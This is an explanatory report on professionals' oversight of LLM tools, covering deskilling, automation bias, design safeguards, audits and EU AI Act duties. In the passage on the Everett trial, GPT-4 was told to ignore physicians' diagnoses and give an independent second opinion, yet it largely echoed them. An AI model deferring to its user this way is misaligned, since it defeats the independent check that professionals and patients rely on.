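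### Pilots who could steer but lost their place

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers took away different parts of the automation to see which skills had lasted.

The pilots had mostly kept their skill at steering and reading the instruments. During the arrival, for instance, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five of 48 cases when flying by hand and in one of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

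The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without an error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The researchers also made an altimeter fail and disabled the warning that would normally report it. Every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters. All five left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who had checked.

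Casner and colleagues did not test these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't prove they had ever been better. But all 16 said they had practised conventional navigation a great deal in their first training, and none had kept it up. The results also fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations had not.

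Checking a diagnosis or a legal argument is more like navigating than steering, so this is a reason for concern about LLMs, though only by analogy. Aviation professionals surveyed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2025) worried that AI would degrade human knowledge and abilities, but a survey of opinion can't show that it has.

### Skill that people have but don't use

According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months. He suggests they behaved differently when the AI was unavailable, perhaps because they had become used to waiting for the software to mark something.

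The clearest evidence that people can have a skill and not use it comes from breast screening. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined the same 60 cases with and without prompts from image-detection software. For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Because these were the same people, lack of skill can't explain the difference. The study was small, and the researchers chose cases with far more software errors than readers normally meet.

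Casner and colleagues found signs of the same problem in pilots. They asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 6.9% of the time when they flew by hand without computer guidance. Those whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors. One explanation is that pilots who habitually stop following the flight gradually forget how to navigate through lack of practice.

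The closest evidence for language models comes from the kidney medicine trial, where clinicians who knew they would receive GPT-5's advice gave worse first answers than the unaided group.

Employers who test their staff only without the software can overlook mistakes that staff make when using it. The breast-screening readers would have done reasonably well in such a test, but the results would not have shown how many cancers they missed with the software on.

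### Learning a new skill with an LLM

On this question, researchers have tested language models directly, usually in short experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. All then took a quiz without AI.

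The programmers with the assistant scored significantly lower on the quiz and were not significantly faster. Anthropic gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without it, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 programmers did not finish the second task.

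The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out what is wrong with code and why. Programmers need this skill to check code that a model has written. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned it by running into more errors and fixing them alone.

Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so the result applies to experienced people learning something new as well as to beginners. They took the quiz immediately, though. The researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to let the model do everything.

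How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
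| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, the lowest scores came from people who asked the model to do the checking for them.

Trials with school pupils and puzzle solvers also suggest that relying on AI can leave people less able to work without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani's team in which high school students practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better than other students during practice but worse in a later exam without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could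 ask AI for help. Those who asked did worse once the help was gone, although people who were struggling may have been more likely to ask.

For medical students the evidence is less direct. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial by Teng's team, in which 111 students who had not yet begun clinical training answered 25 diagnostic questions. Correct LLM explanations did not improve their accuracy, and plausible but wrong ones lowered it. Students who saw the wrong explanations tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right. This shows that novices are poorly equipped to check an LLM. It doesn't show that using one stopped them from learning, because that would require a later test without it.

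*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that experiments repeatedly show AI raising performance during a task while unaided ability stays flat or falls, but that they don't prove this is happening across whole professions.

### Can a tool teach its user?

A tool that points out mistakes could also improve unaided skill. In the Kenyan clinics, officers using AI Consult triggered fewer red alerts over time. An alert responds to what the officer has already entered, so the drop suggests that their first decisions were getting better. But they may also have learned to fill in records in ways that avoided alerts, and Penda was adjusting the alerts during the same period. A test with the tool switched off would help separate these explanations.

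Ong and colleagues also describe a study by Xin's team, in which 372 senior medical students used AI under supervision during a year of hospital training. Students who engaged more with it later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy reported better critical thinking. These were self-ratings. The tools were image-reading software and decision support in patient records, not open-ended chatbots.

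A more objective result comes from image detection. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three endoscopists who had trained with detection software and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, those trained with the software had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. With only three doctors in each group, one or two talented people could account for the difference, even though the study included 6,000 patients.

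Trainees may learn different things from software that marks polyps than from an LLM that writes diagnoses. The polyp software shows them where to look, but they still have to decide what is there. An LLM can supply both the conclusion and the reasoning, which leaves them less to practise.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

A remedy for skill loss should leave people better at the task without the tool than similar people who did not receive the remedy. None of the three most obvious remedies has been directly tested this way among professionals who use LLMs.

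**Scheduled unaided work** is the usual suggestion for experts. In the Polish study, the endoscopists did almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, but their unaided detection rate still fell. If the software caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

What people practise may matter more than how often they practise. In Casner's study, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but only two also switched off the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt that following its instructions by hand is enough to maintain those skills. A doctor who types up a diagnosis the model suggested gets a similar kind of practice, when the useful exercise would be to work out the diagnosis unaided.

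Working without the tool can also harm patients if the tool is good. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which detection software raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, though studies in ordinary practice have found less benefit. Clinicians can avoid this risk by practising on old cases.

Periodic tests without the tool would detect a loss of skill but not restore it. Sánchez proposes them as a safety measure that still needs evaluation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, explains that ordinary work is a poor substitute for a test because two people with very different skills can produce the same AI-assisted output.

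Such tests also need to be large. A hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the change and about 820 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one in a single endoscopist. It would do better to pool results across a department or use prepared cases with known answers. In some of those cases, the tool should be on and giving wrong advice, to identify people who have the skill but have stopped using it.

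**Delaying trainees' access** has some indirect support. The programmers without AI learned more, and the Berlin students who had to diagnose faults unaided before receiving an automated aid later checked it thoroughly. But no trial seems to have compared giving trainees an LLM at the start with giving them one after they reach a set standard. Orzeszko's small study suggests that waiting may be unnecessary for detection software.

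Researchers have tested two alternatives that let learners keep the model. In Bastani's experiment, a version that gave hints but withheld full answers prevented the loss in the later exam. Maier and colleagues left the answers available and tried to change how people used them. In their experiment, 704 participants practised fractions either without AI or with an LLM, and some of the LLM users also saw messages showing how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds that people asked for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their results in a later unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect.

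Working with fractions is very different from practicing medicine or law, but a supervisor could try a similar approach by showing trainees how often they asked the model for an answer before attempting one themselves.

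## Can the design of the tool and the workflow make checking more reliable?

Some design changes help, but researchers have tested most of them only on written cases or on laypeople. Safeguards that make people reject more wrong advice often make them reject more correct advice too. These safeguards also take time, which few trials have measured well.

### A warning light based on three models

The most direct test with professionals is a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, so far available only as a preprint. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases. They could open a prepared recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case, and the researchers had inserted a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks, plus a traffic light and a numerical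 rating for each recommendation.

In the plan that Qazi and colleagues registered, the light works like this:

1. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

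Physicians who saw the light and the benchmark figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As a rough comparison, planted errors had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points in the team's earlier trial, though that trial used a different model.

The overall score doesn't show how the display helped. Physicians may have caught more wrong advice, made more use of right advice, or both. The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure.

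The rule for a red light is weak because it compares two different quantities, the models' stated confidence and ChatGPT's accuracy. If a new version of ChatGPT scored 97% on the benchmarks, an average confidence of 95% would turn the light red, even for a correct recommendation. Physicians would learn to ignore the light if it gave too many false warnings.

Reading a light takes almost no time. But the researchers prepared the recommendations in advance, so the trial doesn't measure how long physicians would wait for three models to rate a live answer.

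### What happens when the three models share an error?

If all three models accept a wrong recommendation, the light will be orange or green, and the physician may check less carefully than with no light. The trial was an easy test for the rating models because the researchers had planted the errors and the models had not made them. ChatGPT's own errors are harder to detect because other models may make the same ones, and one of the three planned raters was GPT-5.1.

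Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

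*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. A physician may therefore find it worth looking at an answer when only one model disagrees, and averaging confidence ratings at least lets one very low rating reduce the result. But some model will also disagree with many correct answers.

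An invented example shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose physicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations without a light. With one, they catch 70% of those marked red but only 25% of those marked orange or green. Errors that the rating models share are never marked red.

| Errors that the rating models share | Errors caught per 100 |
|---|---|
| No light | 40 |
| 20% | 61 |
| 50% | 47.5 |
| 80% | 34 |

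With these figures, the light does more harm than good once the models share more than two-thirds of the errors. A hospital could estimate the real proportion by running the light on its tool's past mistakes, which would be a better test than planted mistakes.

### Should the model or the professional go first?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of work with 70 US physicians. They wrote standing instructions for GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. One group pasted in the case and read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then gave the model both the case and their answer. The model could then produce a table showing where its diagnoses matched the physician's and where they differed, with comments on each diagnosis.

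| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| Physician first, final answer | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physician first, before seeing the model's answer | 75% | Not reported |
| Model alone | 87% | Not applicable |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the model's answer first did 8.9% better, and this difference was statistically significant. (The abstract gives the model's own score as 90%, which seems to be the median.)

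The same physicians scored 75% before the advice and 82% after it, so part of the gain may come from a second look at the case. Knowing that help was coming doesn't seem to have made their first answers worse, though it may have done so for clinicians in the kidney medicine trial. Physicians without GPT-4 had a similar median score, 74%, on the same cases in Goh and colleagues' trial.

Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised scores by only two points in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit the larger gain in their trial to the collaborative design. That is plausible, because both trials used the same cases and scoring, and the model alone did about equally well in each. But only 8% of Everett's participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's. A facilitator also showed Everett's participants how to paste in the whole case, which may have improved the model's answers.

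When the physician went first, the model unexpectedly tended to follow the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. This happened even though the model was instructed to disregard them. Some overlap is natural when both are right, but a gap this large suggests that the model's second opinion partly repeated the physician's.

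It might work better for the physician to record an answer where the model can't see it, have the model analyse the case separately, and then compare the two. The trial didn't test this. It also used no planted errors, so it shows which order produced better answers overall, but not which order was better for catching the model's mistakes. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians consulted the model.

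### Making people answer before they see the advice

Requiring an answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with 199 people choosing ingredients to reduce the carbohydrate in meals. The software made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, made them wait for it, or showed it only on request. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

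Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 US adults answer reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

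| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Kept own answer when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Argument without the final answer | 58% | 63% |

Answering first evidently didn't protect people enough from wrong advice, because those given ordinary advice still gave up their own answer more than half the time when the advice was wrong. But many of those first answers were also wrong, so giving one up didn't always do harm.

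Withholding the answer and highlighting both made people more independent, but people also seemed to use less of the right advice. Only the reminder improved the balance between independence and using right advice, and no version significantly changed final accuracy. In a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, even the reminder did not improve that balance. Each person answered only two questions per task. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes.

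The wording of a question can matter too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts from GPT-4o, some with planted errors. They asked some people to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some to do both, and some to do neither. The assumptions question led to significantly less over-reliance than the what-if question, but not significantly less than asking nothing. Asking both questions was no better. People thought the what-if question was more helpful.

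The best evidence on how much time answering first adds comes from Everett and colleagues. Physicians who did so took 57 seconds longer per case, though the difference could be due to chance. Excluding six people who had not followed the instructions increased it to 92 seconds. Over 20 cases a day, physicians would spend an extra 19 to 31 minutes, roughly as much as an AI scribe saves in the more favourable trials. Employers could reduce this by requiring a one-line answer instead of the full analysis used in the trial, and only for decisions where an error would be serious.

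### Links to sources

A link to a source can make verification faster, and whether people verify seems to depend on how fast it is. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments (731 participants in total) in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared LLM answers. Some answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, or both. Explanations made people more likely to follow the answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

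Each of these questions had one correct answer that a user could confirm on a web page. A doctor asking about treatment may get a link to a 90-page guideline, and reading enough of it to check the answer could take longer than the consultation allows. A link to the exact passage is much more useful.

The same applies to AI scribes. In the earlier example, checking 13 details used up the 78 seconds the scribe had saved. If clicking on a detail opened the matching line of the transcript and cut each check from six seconds to two, the physician would spend 26 seconds checking and still save 52. But the links wouldn't show what the scribe had left out of the note.

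### Displaying the model's confidence

A confidence display is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers marked "80% confident" are right. Many displays instead use a measure that is easier to calculate. The highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested, for example, used the probability that the model assigned to each piece of text. That probability measures how predictable the wording is, and the wording of a false statement can be very predictable.

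Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how often it gives the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the tests. In 48% of those tests, its most common answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check with later Claude models found similar overconfidence.

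An employer can test a confidence display by collecting several hundred past answers, grouping them by the confidence shown and counting how many in each group were right. If answers marked 90% are right only 60% of the time, staff would be better off without the display.

Professionals may not want percentages. The 12 clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues observed disliked probabilistic language. They engaged more critically when a diagram laid out the model's reasoning, or when they had to write the model a clinical note as if referring a patient to a specialist.

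### A second human reader

A second reviewer helps most when they work from the source and don't know what the first reviewer decided. If each reviewer independently catches 40% of the model's errors, together they catch 64%. If the second reviewer knows that the first has already approved the draft, the two will probably catch fewer errors.

Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared pairs with people working alone in a simulated flying task. Pairs were as likely to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss problems the automation failed to report. Each person may have relied on the other, or both may have trusted the automation.

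Full double-checking also roughly doubles the time spent on review, so it makes sense to reserve it for risky cases. Lång and colleagues (2023) did this in a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 80,000 women. Image-analysis software scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one read the rest. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44% without lowering cancer detection. LLM advice rarely comes with such a well-tested risk score, but a hospital could require a second reader for certain types of decision, such as all chemotherapy doses.

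### Auditing a sample of decisions

In an audit, someone re-examines a random sample of outputs that professionals have already accepted. This usually happens too late to help the patient or client concerned, but it can reveal errors that nobody noticed at the time.

Suppose 2% of accepted outputs are wrong. Each output in the sample then has a 98% chance of being right, so the chance that a sample of 150 contains no errors at all is

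**0.98^150 ≈ 0.05**

The audit therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the auditor recognises only 60% of errors, the chance of finding none rises from about 5% to about 16%. An auditor who sees only the finished note, without the recording or transcript, could easily miss 40% of errors.

A clean audit doesn't prove that the tool is safe. If an auditor finds no errors in 150 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. To rule out a rate above 0.5% with the same confidence, the auditor would need about 600 error-free outputs. A small audit also gives an imprecise estimate of the rate, since three errors in 150 could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%.

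Auditing 150 outputs at five minutes each takes 12.5 hours. If a department accepts 3,000 outputs a month, a monthly audit of this size takes an average of 15 seconds per accepted output, far less than having a second person read everything. The department should also sample advice that staff rejected, as the Kenyan trial did with red alerts, because an audit of accepted outputs alone can't show how much good advice staff are discarding.

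Audits also don't show how many errors staff caught. Airport security measures this directly with software that inserts false images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards. A law firm could do something similar with practice documents that never reach a client.

### When is a check only nominal?

None of these safeguards works if the person checking can't use it. Three conditions depend on the employer.

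If a reviewer must clear 30 drafts an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, she can properly check only 12 of them. The employer has to lower the target, add staff, or decide openly which drafts will go out unchecked.

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No amount of training would let someone read a medical record that quickly. The case is extreme, the software wasn't an LLM, and Cigna disputed ProPublica's account.

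The reviewer must have the authority to stop or change the tool's output without first persuading a manager. That authority also depends on small details of the software. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, a busy reviewer will tend to accept. Asking for a short reason in both cases, at least for serious decisions, would remove that bias.

Employers should not penalize reviewers for taking time to check. Reviewers who stop to check finish fewer cases, so ranking staff by speed makes careful reviewers look like poor performers. Ranking them by agreement with the tool has a similar effect. Penda's rankings for resolving red alerts could have had this effect if more of the alerts had been wrong.

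Employers can look for signs that a check no longer catches errors. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, a reviewer who handles 200 outputs should see about ten errors. A reviewer who has corrected none is almost certainly missing them. The employer should then find out whether the cause is the reviewer, the workload or the lack of a source to check against.

### Does human oversight mainly shift the blame?

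Elish (2019) argues that people who supervise automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

The aftermath of the Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The test operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore considerable blame, but US accident investigators had also faulted Uber's staffing and supervision.

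Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require of them. He argues that oversight then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets officials and vendors avoid responsibility for it.

People do catch some errors, especially when they have information the model lacks, like the cardiologist who corrected AMIE by checking the patient's chart. Oversight is therefore of some use, but this doesn't show that it catches enough errors to justify using a particular system.

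Another reply is that the law can let hospitals ask staff to check without blaming them for every error they miss. A hospital could remain liable for errors that its staff had no realistic chance of catching. Aviation is a partial model because its safety investigations aim to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. But courts and licensing bodies make their own decisions, and a doctor who signs an AI scribe's note is usually responsible for it, even if the hospital bought a scribe that keeps no recording to check it against.

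Green doesn't propose removing people, but he would make the institution justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. This seems the best answer to the objection. Before relying on a professional as a safeguard, an employer should test how many errors people in that job catch with the time and sources they will have in practice. If they catch only a few, the employer should change the system or stop using it rather than treat the professional's signature as protection.

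### Is better design more effective than training?

None of the LLM trials described here directly compared training with tool design. Qazi and colleagues varied the display but gave it only to physicians who already had AI training. Their result shows that training had left room for improvement, but not how the display would have worked without training. In the JudgeGPT trial, some judges had the same tool but took different courses, and the tool's design didn't vary. To separate the effects, a trial would need to give some participants the training, some the redesigned tool, some both and some neither.

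In an experiment with automation that predates language models, Skitka and colleagues varied whether people worked in pairs and what instruction they received. Training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong automated instructions that people followed, while adding a second person did not. Neither helped people notice problems that the automation had failed to report.

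## What must employers do under general AI law?

In the European Union, employers must do something to help staff understand the AI systems they use, but no general law requires a particular course, test or standard. From December 2027 at the earliest, a stricter duty will require employers to entrust "high-risk" systems to people with the right competence, training and authority. The United States has no general equivalent for private employers.

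Both EU duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act distinguishes deployers from providers, the companies that develop an AI system and supply it under their own name.

### Article 4: AI literacy for all staff

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), replaced that wording. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

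The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system, and whom it will affect. They must also cover other people who operate AI on the employer's behalf, such as contractors.

Lawyers call this an obligation of means (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The employer has to make a suitable effort but doesn't have to achieve a particular result. The old wording also required only the employer's best effort, but under it a regulator could have asked whether staff knew enough. Now the main question is whether the employer's measures suited its staff and the way they use AI.

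After the Digital Omnibus, the AI Act still defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Either a general talk or practice with planted errors could meet that definition. Article 4 does not require employers to test whether staff can catch a wrong answer.

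### The Commission's guidance

The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a Q&A from May 2025, explains the old wording, but most of its advice doesn't depend on the changed words. Staff who use ChatGPT to write or translate text should learn about its specific risks, such as invented information. Asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough, and high-risk systems may call for further measures. Employers don't have to measure what staff know, although Burges Salmon's *AI literacy* reports that the Commission thinks measuring it may be useful.

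According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), the Commission considers literacy more important when a professional oversees the AI and makes the final decision, because people can't provide genuine oversight of a system they don't understand. The Commission did not plan guidance for particular sectors, so hospitals and law firms have had to work from the same general advice.

The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, must recommend common objectives. None of this guidance binds the courts.

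### Why the EU kept a weaker duty

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the changes that became the Digital Omnibus. Annexa's *EU AI Act Article 4* explains that the proposal would have turned the literacy duty into mere encouragement. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to keep a binding duty with a lower standard, and the final law does the same.

The new regulation softens the AI literacy duty because, according to its preamble, strict obligations don't suit every kind of employer and create extra work, particularly for smaller firms. Under the preamble, employers should still prioritize AI literacy regardless of legal duties and penalties. The point about different kinds of employers is reasonable, since a two-person firm that translates its menus with AI needs much less training than a hospital. But Article 4 already allowed for differences in context, so clearer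 guidance might have solved the problem.

The EU's data protection authorities argued in January 2026 that any new role for governments should add to the employer's duty rather than replace it. KI-Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the final compromise as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026), but it offers AI courses and so has an interest in the outcome.

The softer wording may reduce safety only slightly if employers would just have bought general courses, because no trial has shown that these courses help professionals catch a model's mistakes. It could reduce safety more where an employer would otherwise have trained staff on the tool they use and checked what they had learned.

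### Human oversight of high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses, though there is an exception for some minor tasks, such as narrow procedural ones.

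Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene or stop it.

Article 14 mentions automation bias but not under-reliance, although the kidney medicine trial found many more cases of clinicians not using correct advice than of automation bias. An employer that trained staff only to resist the system would follow the law's emphasis but might make their decisions worse.

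For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for the police. Article 14 does not require a second person to confirm the output of any other kind of system.

Article 26(2) requires employers, as deployers, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them in doing it. The list does not include time, but a reviewer with too many drafts to check properly could argue that she lacks the required support.

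Article 26(2) demands more than Article 4. Cabral (2025), a legal researcher, argues that an overseer needs specialised knowledge of the particular system, while other staff need a more general understanding. In practice, this means overseers need training on the specific tool. Providers must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limitations. The 2026 amendment postponed Article 26(2), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, but did not weaken it.

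| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Articles 14 and 26(2) apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Tools that help judges research and apply the law; emergency patient triage; some police tools | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Section A of Annex I | Many AI medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under Section B of Annex I | Aircraft, cars | Not directly; transport law applies instead |

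A research assistant for judges, like JudgeGPT in Pakistan, would therefore probably be high-risk in the EU. The same software sold only to law firms probably would not be, because the list covers work by or for judicial authorities. Police use of a general chatbot to look up a football match would not normally be high-risk either.

If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. This also covers units of the same system sold later, as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Vendors of LLM products often replace the underlying language model, and it is unclear how large an update must be to count as a significant design change.

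### A doctor uses a chatbot, then a certified product

Suppose that in October 2026 a doctor in an EU hospital asks a general chatbot what could explain a patient's symptoms. She then enters the case into a diagnostic product that an outside body had to assess as a medical device.

If the hospital supplies or permits the chatbot, the hospital is its deployer and Article 4 applies. The Commission thinks this duty covers all AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. Cabral disagrees, because the Act defines literacy in relation to people's rights and obligations under it. He argues that Article 4 therefore can't cover systems for which the Act creates none. The dispute probably makes no difference for chatbots, because the Act requires their providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI. It might matter for software that only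 schedules operating theatres.

It is less clear who the deployer is if the doctor uses her own account without permission. The Act's exception for personal use doesn't apply, since she is asking about a patient. She might be the deployer, because the definition includes individuals, or the hospital might be, because she is doing its work. A hospital that knows its doctors do this and ignores it would find it harder to deny responsibility.

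Whether the chatbot is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intends, as shown by its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A general chatbot doesn't become a diagnostic product because one doctor asks it about a diagnosis, so Articles 14 and 26(2) would normally not apply to it even after 2028. But a company that advertised its chatbot to hospitals for diagnosis could hardly deny that diagnosis was an intended purpose.

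Classification is harder when a system is marketed for general use. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification address systems presented as useful in many contexts without a specific exclusion of high-risk uses, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Providers therefore have a reason to exclude diagnosis explicitly, even if they know doctors will ask for diagnoses anyway.

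Under Article 25, the hospital would also become a provider if it changed the intended purpose of a general system so that the system became high-risk. The Act doesn't specify exactly which uses amount to such a change. Pasting one case into a model is unlikely to be enough, but connecting the model to patient records, writing standing instructions and presenting the result to staff as a diagnostic aid might well be. Penda built AI Consult in much this way, so a European clinic that copied it could take on a provider's duties.

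The certified product is easier to classify. It is high-risk under the product route because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The doctor's final say doesn't change this, because human involvement doesn't affect classification under the draft guidelines, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act*.

| Duty under the AI Act | General chatbot | Certified product |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes, now | Yes, now |
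| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Normally no | Provider, from 2 August 2028 |
| Assign competent, trained overseers (Article 26(2)) | Normally no | Hospital, from 2 August 2028 |
| Follow instructions, monitor use and keep logs (Article 26) | Normally no | Hospital, from 2 August 2028 |

The dates for the certified product assume that the relief for older systems doesn't apply. The Commission can also limit Article 14 where medical device law already gives equal protection. It can't limit Article 26(2) in this way, so the hospital would still have to choose trained people.

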